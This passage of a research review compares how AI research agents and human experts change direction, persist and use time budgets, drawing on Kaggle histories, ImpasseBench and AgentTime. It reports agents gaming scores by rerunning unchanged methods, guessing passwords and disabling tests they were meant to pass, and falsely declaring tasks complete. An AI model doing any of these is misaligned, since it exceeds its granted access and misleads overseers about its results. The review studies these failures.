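Bose's vignettes isolate past spending best, because the two versions differ only in whether they mention it. But they also state that stopping is better. The search agents had to work this out, which is closer to what a research agent faces, but their past work came with a misleading lead. In the fishing game, a fuller net is also closer to completion, so the game can't separate a sunk-cost effect from a tendency to finish.

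The tests gave different results partly because some prompts left the model less to evaluate. Models mostly ignored past investment when the prompt listed clear results or said which option was better. They persisted more often when they had to infer that an approach was failing, and when the prompt supplied personal reasons to continue. This pattern is only suggestive, because none of the studies changed only whether the model had to infer the failure itself. Barkett and colleagues gave o4-mini both a case with clear results and one with personal reasons to continue, but the two cases also differed in other ways.

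Much of the remaining variation in results comes from the choice of model. On the same search test, dead-end content lowered scores by anywhere from 0 points for MiniMax M2.5 to 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. In the fishing game, one model gave up too early and another almost never gave up. The investment case and the vignettes each tested a single model, so their results are weak evidence of how another model would respond to the same prompts.

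## How often research agents and human experts change direction

Lim and colleagues found a 2.1% rate of strategy change in agents, but there is no human rate to compare it with. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on the same problems. People changed direction at 25% of steps, one agent at 9% and another at 58%, although both agents ran on the same language model.

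### Matching records from Kaggle

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. Many competitors write their code in notebooks on the site, which keeps every version they save. Yan and colleagues reconstructed 4,465 of these version histories from 134 competitions. They then ran agents on seven of those competitions, for which they had 430 human histories. Each agent run in the main comparison had twelve hours.

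The agents used two scaffolds. Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent, edits one set of files in a single loop and keeps no record of alternative branches. MLEvolve builds a tree of candidate solutions, each a modification of an earlier one, and keeps several branches active at once. Both ran on gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the same task instructions and computing budget, so differences between them come mainly from the scaffold.

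Yan and colleagues compared the records by matching each version that a person saved with a version that an agent prepared for submission. They labelled every step from one version to the next with the operations it performed, its apparent purpose, its size and its effect on the score. The corpus has 151,088 versions, too many to label by hand, so gpt-5.4-mini labelled a sample and two smaller models trained on its labels did the rest. When the researchers checked 100 of the purpose labels, they agreed with 81%. The operation labels, which determine whether a step counts as a change of direction, are less certain. When two models labelled the same steps independently, their labels overlapped by 64% on average, even with broad categories.

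Yan and colleagues call a change of direction a pivot. An edit counts as a pivot if it changes the pretrained model the solution builds on, the way the solution represents the data, its training objective, or the method of estimating its score on new data.

### Pivots and what followed them

The 9% figure for Codex is uncertain. In the ten twelve-hour runs, the six longest had pivot rates between 1.6% and 4.8%. Two of the four short runs, with seven and eight steps, had rates of 57% and 63%, and the other two had no pivots. Yan and colleagues found a rate of 2.8% when they pooled all the steps. Codex pivoted less than people in every long run, but the size of the gap depends on how the average is calculated.

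The pivot rate also depends on what counts as a step. In one representative Codex run, 1,290 graded commits (saved states of the code) contained 16 distinct versions. Four pivots in such a run would be 27% of the steps between versions but 0.3% of the steps between commits.

To test whether pivots helped, Yan and colleagues scored each of the three steps after a pivot as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. The average was +0.089 for people and −0.008 for MLEvolve. The human gain is modest, about what 30 improvements and 21 declines in every 100 steps would give. Comparing these steps with those that follow ordinary edits would show whether the pivots caused the gain.

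Yan and colleagues write that only the human pivots improve results, but they also say that Codex gains as much as a person the few times it pivots. The evidence that pivots failed to help is therefore stronger for MLEvolve than for Codex, which made too few pivots to judge.

Codex spent much of its time on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. In 78% of its ensemble edits, it only adjusted the weights of the existing models. Among people, adding or changing a model in the ensemble raised the chance that the next version would improve by 6.4 percentage points, while adjusting the weights lowered it by 5.8 points. Neither kind of edit changed that chance for Codex. The task instructions may have encouraged this, because they listed ensembling among the things to try with spare time and let the agent check its score without limit. But they also suggested trying another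 pretrained model, which would have been a pivot.

### Returning to abandoned work

People also go back to approaches they have dropped. Yan and colleagues detect this by comparing the labels that describe each version. They calculate the similarity of two versions by dividing the number of labels the versions share by the number of distinct labels across both.

Suppose version 4 has labels a, b, c, d and e, version 6 has a, f, g and h, and version 7 has a, b, c, d and f.

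- Versions 4 and 7 share four of six labels, so their similarity is 0.67.
- Versions 6 and 7 share two of seven, so theirs is 0.29.
- Versions 4 and 6 share one of eight, so theirs is 0.13.

Version 7 counts as a return to version 4 because it is at least 0.6 similar to version 4 and clearly closer to it than to version 6, while the work in between was less than 0.5 similar to version 4. Someone who stays with the same approach does not meet the last condition.

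| | Top competitors | Other competitors | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible versions that returned to earlier work | 9.1% | 7.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Returns that beat the version returned to | 78.5% | 63.9% | Too few | None |
| Recovered after falling below their best score | 79.4% | 72.1% | 89.0% | 41.1% |

Codex returned to earlier work once in 658 eligible versions. At the rate of the top competitors (those in the top 40% by final rank), it would have done so about 60 times. Codex recovered from a fall in its score more often than people did, usually by tuning its current solution until the score rose again. Yan and colleagues conclude that Codex can recover from a setback but lacks a searchable history of its own work. They suggest giving agents a tool for retrieving earlier states, which would test this explanation.

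The 78.5% figure overstates the benefit of returning to an earlier approach, because people learn things and improve other parts of their code in the meantime, so a later version would often beat an earlier one anyway. The best competitors returned only slightly more often than the rest, whereas stronger chess experts were much more likely than weaker ones to get past a familiar solution.

MLEvolve's zero is hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues treated each path through its tree, from the first candidate to a final one, as a separate history. If the search goes back to an old candidate and develops it further, the work it did in the meantime lies on a different path. The new path goes straight from the old candidate to its successor, so it shows no departure or return. The paths were also short, with a median of five versions.

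### A planning prompt based on human practice

Yan and colleagues next tested whether instructions could make Codex work more like successful competitors. They wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that banned habits such as long runs of small adjustments and asked for others, such as combining several kinds of model early. They also reminded the agent every 30 minutes to check seven questions, including whether it had been stuck on the same kind of task for three or more steps.

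With the prompt, Codex adjusted ensemble weights about a fifth as often and began making the small early edits typical of people. Sometimes it overreacted. The prompt banned testing on a single held-out portion of the data, and Codex stopped completely, although top competitors still do this in about a quarter of their versions.

The prompt explicitly asked Codex to move between kinds of work more often, but Codex did so less often. Its main kind of work (training, ensembling, validation or data preparation) changed on 2.2% of steps with the prompt, compared with 7.1% in the earlier Codex runs and 13–14% for people. Yan and colleagues conclude that instructions can change particular practices but not the rhythm of the work.

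Scores improved on five of the seven competitions and stayed about the same on the other two. Some of the gains probably came from rescuing failed runs. On one competition the score rose from 0.545 to 0.877, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. On another it rose from 0.023 to 0.781, where 1 is perfect.

In Yan and colleagues' tests, reminders without the planning advice beat the original instructions on three competitions by 0.017 to 0.038, more than the 0.01 or so by which repeated runs differed. These scores don't fully support their claim that such reminders did no better than the original instructions, which is their reason for attributing the gains to the content of the prompt. The full prompt scored higher still on all three, but most conditions had only one run per competition, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

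### Limits of the comparison

The human experts had weeks, while the agents had twelve hours. Replacing a pretrained model may take several hours of training, which is a small part of a three-week competition but a large part of an agent's time. By the decision rule, an agent with less time left should pivot less often. A human version can also contain days of thought and experiments, so people have more chances to pivot between one version and the next.

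Kaggle's records hold only public, saved versions, but competitors also work on their own computers, and some tidy up a notebook before publishing it. In the seven competitions, 21% of the human histories contained at least one version nearly identical to someone else's code. Some apparent changes of direction may therefore be a person adopting another competitor's solution, whereas the agents had instructions not to look up such solutions.

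Yan and colleagues kept only human histories with at least five versions over at least three days, so their sample favours people who kept going over those who tried one idea and gave up. They repeated their main comparisons using only the human versions that had scores, and again after applying most of the same filters to the agents. The gaps between humans and agents remained, but the detailed results don't cover pivots, only debugging, ensembling and the overall mix of edits.

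The evidence on agents is also limited. The twelve-hour comparison uses 107 overlapping paths from ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve runs. All thirteen runs used a small model, so a frontier model in the same scaffolds might behave differently.

### Why these rates don't match other studies

Codex's 9% and the 2.1% that Lim and colleagues found are not directly comparable because they measure different things. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) uses a third definition, based on what agents do after producing an unusually novel solution to a Kaggle task. A language model classifies whether the agent refined that approach, abandoned it for a fundamentally different one or moved back towards a standard human solution.

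The same edit can count as a change under one definition and not under another:

| Edit | Yan and colleagues | Lim and colleagues | *Can LLM Agents Discover?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New way to estimate the score, same model | Change | No change | No change |
| Full fine-tuning replaced with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, same model and objective | No change | Change | No change |
| Decision trees replaced with a neural network | Change | Does not arise, because the task fixes the model | Change |

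The studies also divide the work into different units. Lim and colleagues count only experiments that train a model, whereas Yan and colleagues count every saved or submitted version, including those that changed only the final processing of the predictions. Comparisons are informative only within a study, where the same definition applies to people and agents.

### People and agents with the same time limit

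*PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate machine learning papers, avoids one of the main problems with the Kaggle comparison by giving people and agents the same time limit. Eight people who held or were studying for a machine learning PhD attempted papers from a subset of four, and OpenAI's o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours. The model was ahead in the early hours, while the people were probably still reading, but they overtook it after 24 hours.

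Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes an Anthropic hiring test in which candidates make a program run faster on a simulated chip. Candidates could use AI tools. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two-hour limit.

AI agents have also competed against human experts in programming contests. AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, runs "heuristic" contests, in which competitors keep improving a solution to a problem that has no practical way to find the perfect answer. According to Sakana AI, its ALE-Agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people in December 2025. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems came second in the 2025 annual final and first in the 2026 final.

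| Comparison | Time limit | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating papers, o1 | Up to 36 hours | o1 at first, people after 24 hours |
| AtCoder final 2025, OpenAI model | 10 hours | The model for most of the contest, one person at the end |
| AtCoder contest, December 2025, ALE-Agent | 4 hours | The agent |
| Anthropic hiring test, Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | Level with the best person |
| AtCoder final 2026, OpenAI system | 2 days | The system |

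The 2025 results for o1 and OpenAI's contest model suggest that people gained more from extra time than the models did, but the 2026 final is evidence that this isn't always true. The organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, and the previous year's winner still guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score.

The hiring test is scored by the number of clock cycles the program needs, so lower is better. Opus 4.5 reached 1,579 cycles after two hours in Anthropic's test software and 1,487 after 11.5 hours, an improvement of about 6%. The best person without a time limit did substantially better than any Claude model, but Hume does not say how long that took, so this comparison can't show whether people or Claude models gain more per hour.

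Two other studies looked at extra time for agents but did not time people on the same tasks. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave six models different time limits on long engineering tasks, and every model scored higher with more time. Lee and colleagues found no link between how long an agent ran and the quality of its research paper, but their agents chose how long to work. Cole and colleagues set the time limits themselves, so their study is better evidence on whether extra time helps.

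The same time limit also doesn't hold people and agents to the same amount of effort. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to language models in four hours, which cost about $1,300 in total. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists rules that closed submissions from 22:00 to 08:00, which gave people time to sleep. If OpenAI's system kept working overnight, it had about ten more hours than they did.

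Very few of these comparisons record how the work was done in addition to the score, and none reports how often people and agents changed direction. Sakana AI published ALE-Agent's logs, but there are no matching logs of the people it beat. Kirgis and colleagues' detailed logs of six-day research runs also cover only the agents. Of the eight earlier benchmarks Yan and colleagues reviewed, only RE-Bench and HCAST have full records of human attempts. But RE-Bench, which limits tasks to eight hours, has only part of the code that agents wrote along the way, and HCAST has none.

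The process matters because different behaviour can produce the same score. In Hume's account, Opus 4.5 stopped partway through the test, convinced that it had reached a limit set by the chip's memory. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a trick that avoided the limit. The final scores alone would not reveal that the model, which did as well as the best person, had needed a hint that a better solution existed.

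### Research tasks with an automatic score

Agents may not need to change direction often if they can test many ideas quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models to behave better, for example to deceive less or to stop agreeing with users' mistakes. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and benchmarks scored it automatically. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

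Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a training method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, or up to 32 agent-hours with five agents working in parallel.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted their ideas without a chance to test and improve them. The agents' result is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good and random scoring error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the true value. Some agents exploited this by rerunning an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, which Chen and colleagues classed as cheating and excluded.

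According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal in the same summary, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 60–70% of the gap.

The agents did well while exploring a narrow range of ideas. On the problem of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods used one published technique. The variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly as their scores rose, and they did not get better results on problems where they explored more broadly. Starting an agent from a human idea, with permission to abandon it later, did not help either.

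On two problems, Chen and colleagues' agents switched from supervised training to preference training once preference training performed better. Lim and colleagues' agents rarely made such a switch. Chen and colleagues' agents may have switched more readily because each attempt began in a fresh session, with a file of past results and a shared ranking of methods that made a better alternative easy to see. When the researchers removed the agents' shared forum on one problem, the score fell by about six points, but this result is only suggestive because each condition had a single run.

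These findings apply to problems with quick, automatic scores. When experiments take days or have no automatic score, an agent can't try 150 versions of a familiar idea, so choosing the right direction matters more.

### Too many changes of direction

Mental set, design fixation and escalation of commitment all explain why people change course too rarely. They might explain Codex's behaviour, but they predict the opposite of MLEvolve's 58%. Both scaffolds used the same model, so a fixed tendency towards rigidity in that model can't by itself explain the results.

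One could defend the rigidity account by arguing that MLEvolve forces changes its model would not otherwise make. Some evidence supports this. MLEvolve makes large edits, which are more likely to touch the data representation or the training objective. Yan and colleagues also found that it rarely replaced the pretrained model, and that much of its work produced close variants of what it already had. An agent can therefore have a high pivot rate while its main idea stays the same. But then the pivot rate doesn't measure rigidity well, and Codex's low rate is also weaker evidence of rigidity.

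Whatever the cause, changing direction more often is not a remedy by itself. If changing direction would be right at 20 of 100 steps, an agent that changes at random, ignoring its results, will be right in only 20% of its changes on average, however often it changes.

| Share of steps at which it changes | Right changes | Missed changes | Needless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 15 | 20 |
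| 60% | 12 | 8 | 48 |

The middle agent pivots as often as people do on Kaggle but still fails to pivot in three-quarters of the cases where it should. It lacks a way to recognize those cases. Yan and colleagues argue that each scaffold follows one policy throughout a run. They propose, but have not tested, a controller that would decide whether to pivot based on the current state of the work.

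## How agents use a fixed time budget

In long research runs, agents have both given up too soon and persisted too long. They dropped ambitious ideas within hours, stayed with a weak one for days, and then stopped with time and money left.

### Six days on an unpublished research question

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a finished paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

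They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about building a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with $3,000 of model credits, a separate allowance for GPUs, and six days. The researchers added the sixth day because, after five days, both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time.

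The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented GPUs that kept crashing. The original authors still rejected both papers by a wide margin, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. These are only two papers, and the authors knew that an AI had written them.

### Quick rejections, then no new approach

In pilot runs, agents committed to an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The persona agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It saw some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

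The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. That left about 106 of the 120 hours before its original deadline (Kirgis and colleagues say 110), but it never tried another approach. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper reporting the negative result. Its grader called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

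Both agents started with their boldest idea, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it within the first ten hours when the test failed. Each later idea was more modest, so the agents ended up with the weakest. They then stayed with it too long because they had rejected the alternatives too quickly.

Evidence against the remaining idea then accumulated. A subagent that saw only the paper reviewed successive drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. This is partly excusable because both papers deserved rejection, so neither the agents nor Kirgis and colleagues could tell whether the subagent recognised bad papers or rejected everything.

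The persona agent did make one late attempt at something new, using the extra day for a nine-hour test of another method, which failed.

A software fault accidentally tested whether a long context was keeping the agents on their approach. It reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the persona agent's five times, erasing the accumulated context each time. Neither agent started over after a reset. But the scaffold pointed them back to their project files, which described the approach they had already chosen, so the resets did not give them a fresh start.

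The persona agent used just over a third of its model credits and the detector agent about 40%, although the instructions encouraged them to spend what was left. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

### The same question with a second model

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same limits on time and money. This time, whenever the agent stopped with budget remaining, the scaffold had another instance of the model review the paper and then restarted the agent. The run is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped early by itself.

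The agent made the opposite budgeting error, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began larger experiments on one of them, which left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset for its tests, an improvement on the first run, but produced no new method.

The researchers still disagree about the cause, and their explanations range from a lack of creativity to epistemic lock-in (holding on to an early conclusion). They call this a failure of "creative problem solving" because that phrase describes what the task required, whereas most of the other terms describe a possible mechanism.

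Giving a stuck agent a good idea would help separate these explanations. An agent that only lacked creativity should adopt the idea and do well, while a locked-in agent should reject it, as Lim and colleagues' agent rejected its evaluator's advice. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) ran a similar test in *ResearchGym*, but supplied the idea at the start. They built five tasks from 2025 conference papers by removing each paper's method and asking agents to beat the older methods that remained. In some runs, they also told a GPT-5 agent the core idea of the missing method.

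On one task, training a model on new categories without losing old ones, the agent reached 78.5% accuracy with the idea, compared with 80.4% in its best run without it and 86.8% for the older method. On another, the agent described the idea correctly, but the component it built produced no data. The idea helped on a third task, though the result was still below the older method's. Having the right idea was not enough for GPT-5, and weak execution probably explains part of the failure. Newer models may execute better.

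### Extra hours, cancelled jobs and a frozen log

One remedy for agents that stop too early is to make them continue, which *ResearchGym* also tested. Its GPT-5 agent normally had 12 hours and $10 per task, and its scores levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

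This makes early stopping look less harmful, because under the decision rule an agent loses little by stopping if it would only have repeated itself. However, the engineering agents that Cole and colleagues tested scored higher with more time, so the value of extra hours depends on the task and the agent.

Agents on *ResearchGym* also misjudged whether their experiments were still running. One launched three training jobs in parallel, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. It scored zero on the task. Another agent, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, made the reverse mistake when its training crashed. The training log stopped changing at 12:57. Almost eight hours later, the agent checked the log six times within an hour and a half, remarked that the timestamp was stuck, and decided that the computer was probably holding back the output.

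In both cases the log wasn't changing, but one agent gave up and the other waited. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute the long wait to agents checking whether a process exists and whether the GPU is busy, rather than whether the work has advanced. An agent that checks only these things could quit too early or wait too long, depending on what it assumes about a job whose log isn't changing.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe another abandoned job in *InnovatorBench*. An agent with roughly 21 hours left in its budget started a training run that needed about ten. It noted that progress was slow and its time limited, and killed the run to look for something faster. Waiting would have left at least 11 hours for another attempt. Wu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration and don't report how often agents did this across the benchmark's 20 research tasks.

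*Agon*, whose system dropped an idea after one negative experiment, lists "premature abandonment", "learned helplessness" and moving on to writing too soon among the system's failures. According to the paper, a second agent checking the first can correct premature abandonment and early writing, but learned helplessness needs a person to step in case by case. The list shows that these failures happen but gives no counts.

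### When an agent has seen enough to stop

None of these cases establishes when an agent should have stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does, called ImpasseBench. It adds faults to the computing environment of 102 software repair tasks that agents could in principle solve. The most severe faults, such as a read-only disk, require outside help, while others go away if the agent tries again.

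For each lasting fault, the researchers listed what an agent must observe and attempt before it can know what the problem is. The point of sufficient evidence is the first step at which the agent's record includes everything on that list. For example, if the agent has to edit a folder that belongs to the computer's administrator, one refused edit is not sufficient. The agent must also try to change the folder's permissions and be refused.

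An agent over-persists if it continues past the point where it should hand off the task, when only outside help can remove the fault. It hands off prematurely if it stops before that point or gives up on a temporary fault without retrying.

Chen and colleagues ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps, once with basic tools and once with an extra tool for handing the problem to a person. The table covers the faults that needed outside help.

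| | Basic tools | With handover tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reached sufficient evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average step at which they reached it | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Continued until the run hit its limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |

The agents almost always had the evidence but often failed to act on it, like the search agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues call this the evidence-action gap. The extra steps on ImpasseBench could also do harm. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, and every request for such an action that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence.

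Adding the handover tool made a large difference, but the experiment doesn't show why. Agents with the basic tools could already end a run and mark the work as unverified. The new tool came with an instruction to use it for lasting problems, so either the tool or the instruction may have caused the change.

Results also varied widely between models. With basic tools, the two GPT-5.6 models never hit the limit, while the handover tool cut the share of Kimi K2.5 runs that hit it by 73 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model rarely hit the limit, but it usually declared the task complete instead of asking for help, and it used the handover tool in only 19.7% of these runs. On a separate set of tasks, a program that pointed out the accumulated evidence raised its handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. After a handover, someone has to fix the fault before the repair can continue. The researchers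 had a script do this in that test, and the share of completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Agents also sometimes handed over too early when it was easier to do so. One temporary fault cleared after two failed calls, but in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over without writing any repair. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though this drop could be due to chance.

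### Working for a set length of time

An agent also has to keep track of time to use a budget well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for the whole of a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times longer |
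|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 1.9 times |

The last column comes from comparing runs of the same task. If working time grows as the requested time raised to the power β, then β was 0.24 for Fable, so requesting 16 times as long increased its working time only about 1.9 times (16^0.24 ≈ 1.9). Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. On the longest request for each task, it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after using about 30% of the requested time.

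Research is more open-ended than most of these tasks, and Fable adjusted better on the open-ended ones. On the five groups of tasks where there is always more to improve, β was 0.77, so a request to work 16 times longer would yield about 8.5 times as much work. On the other thirteen groups, β was 0.16, and the same request would yield only 1.6 times as much. Swapping the scaffolds on a smaller set of tasks left most of the gap between Fable and Astra in place, so the difference comes mainly from the model.

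An agent can keep to its time budget without using all of it. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined, the agent appeared to finish and then issued a command to sleep.

### Three explanations

Agents may stay with an approach and stop early because they misjudge how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*) found that models overestimated the duration of their own tasks by a factor of four to seven. They predicted minutes, as if a person were doing the work, when it took seconds. On longer, multi-step tasks, their estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

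Overestimating how long work will take could cause both behaviours. Suppose an agent overestimates sixfold. With 30 hours left, it expects a new approach that would take 8 hours to take 48, so it stays with the old one. Later, with 7 hours left, it expects a useful 2-hour experiment to take 12, so it stops.

Kirgis and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the unspent budgets. Agents learned from text written by people, and they don't seem to recognise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The researchers did not record how long the agents expected a restart to take, so it is a guess that the same misjudgement explains why agents stay with a failed approach. The explanation is also of little help with ImpasseBench, where more time could not have removed the fault.

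Training may also reward agents for a finished product. An agent trained this way would keep working while the product is missing and stop as soon as it has something to submit. That fits the detector agent's negative paper, the Qwen model's claims of completion and Fable's failure to adjust to the time requested. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards completion, but they did not compare versions of a model trained with and without it. Their models behaved very differently from one another, so this kind of training in general can't fully explain the behavior.

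Finally, the task may offer no acceptable way to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no option to abstain, which they acknowledge may have led to the negative paper. The best evidence for this explanation is that fewer agents ran to the limit once a handover tool let them pass the problem on. That result comes from repair tasks with a known fault, and a research agent seldom has such clear evidence that its project is hopeless.

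The requirement to write a paper also can't explain why an agent left seven hours unused when it might have improved that paper. An experimenter could rerun the six-day projects and let agents submit a report of failed attempts instead. If the requirement caused the weak papers, more agents should choose the report. But agents might also choose it after five hours, much as GPT-5.6 Terra gave up on faults that would have cleared.

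### A person under the same deadline

Human researchers facing a deadline do some of this too. With a day left, they may write up a weak result, answer a reviewer's objection with a caveat, or cancel a slow job in favour of a quicker one. They face the same pressure when a project doesn't let them abstain, because they may have to submit something.

Other parts of the agents' behavior resemble people's less closely. In Heath's studies of mental budgets, people quit when they had spent what they set aside, whereas the Opus 4.8 agents quit with most of their credits left. People also tend to underestimate how long a task will take (the planning fallacy), while the agents' forecasts in *AgentTime* were mostly too high. Fable works too long when asked to work for a short time and too briefly when asked to work for a long time, which does resemble Vierordt's law, a human bias in judging durations.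 But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's simpler explanation is that Fable works for as long as the task needs.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a person would have abandoned the failing approach sooner and used the remaining hours. This is plausible, and Kaggle competitors returned to earlier work far more often than agents did. But no human researcher attempted the two questions in six days, and the original authors had months and much more computing time.

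Even if people did behave the same way, that behavior could be right for them and wrong for an agent. A researcher with 24 hours left usually shouldn't start again, because new experiments and a new draft would take weeks. The detector agent tested six approaches in fourteen hours, so it had time to try several more on its last day.
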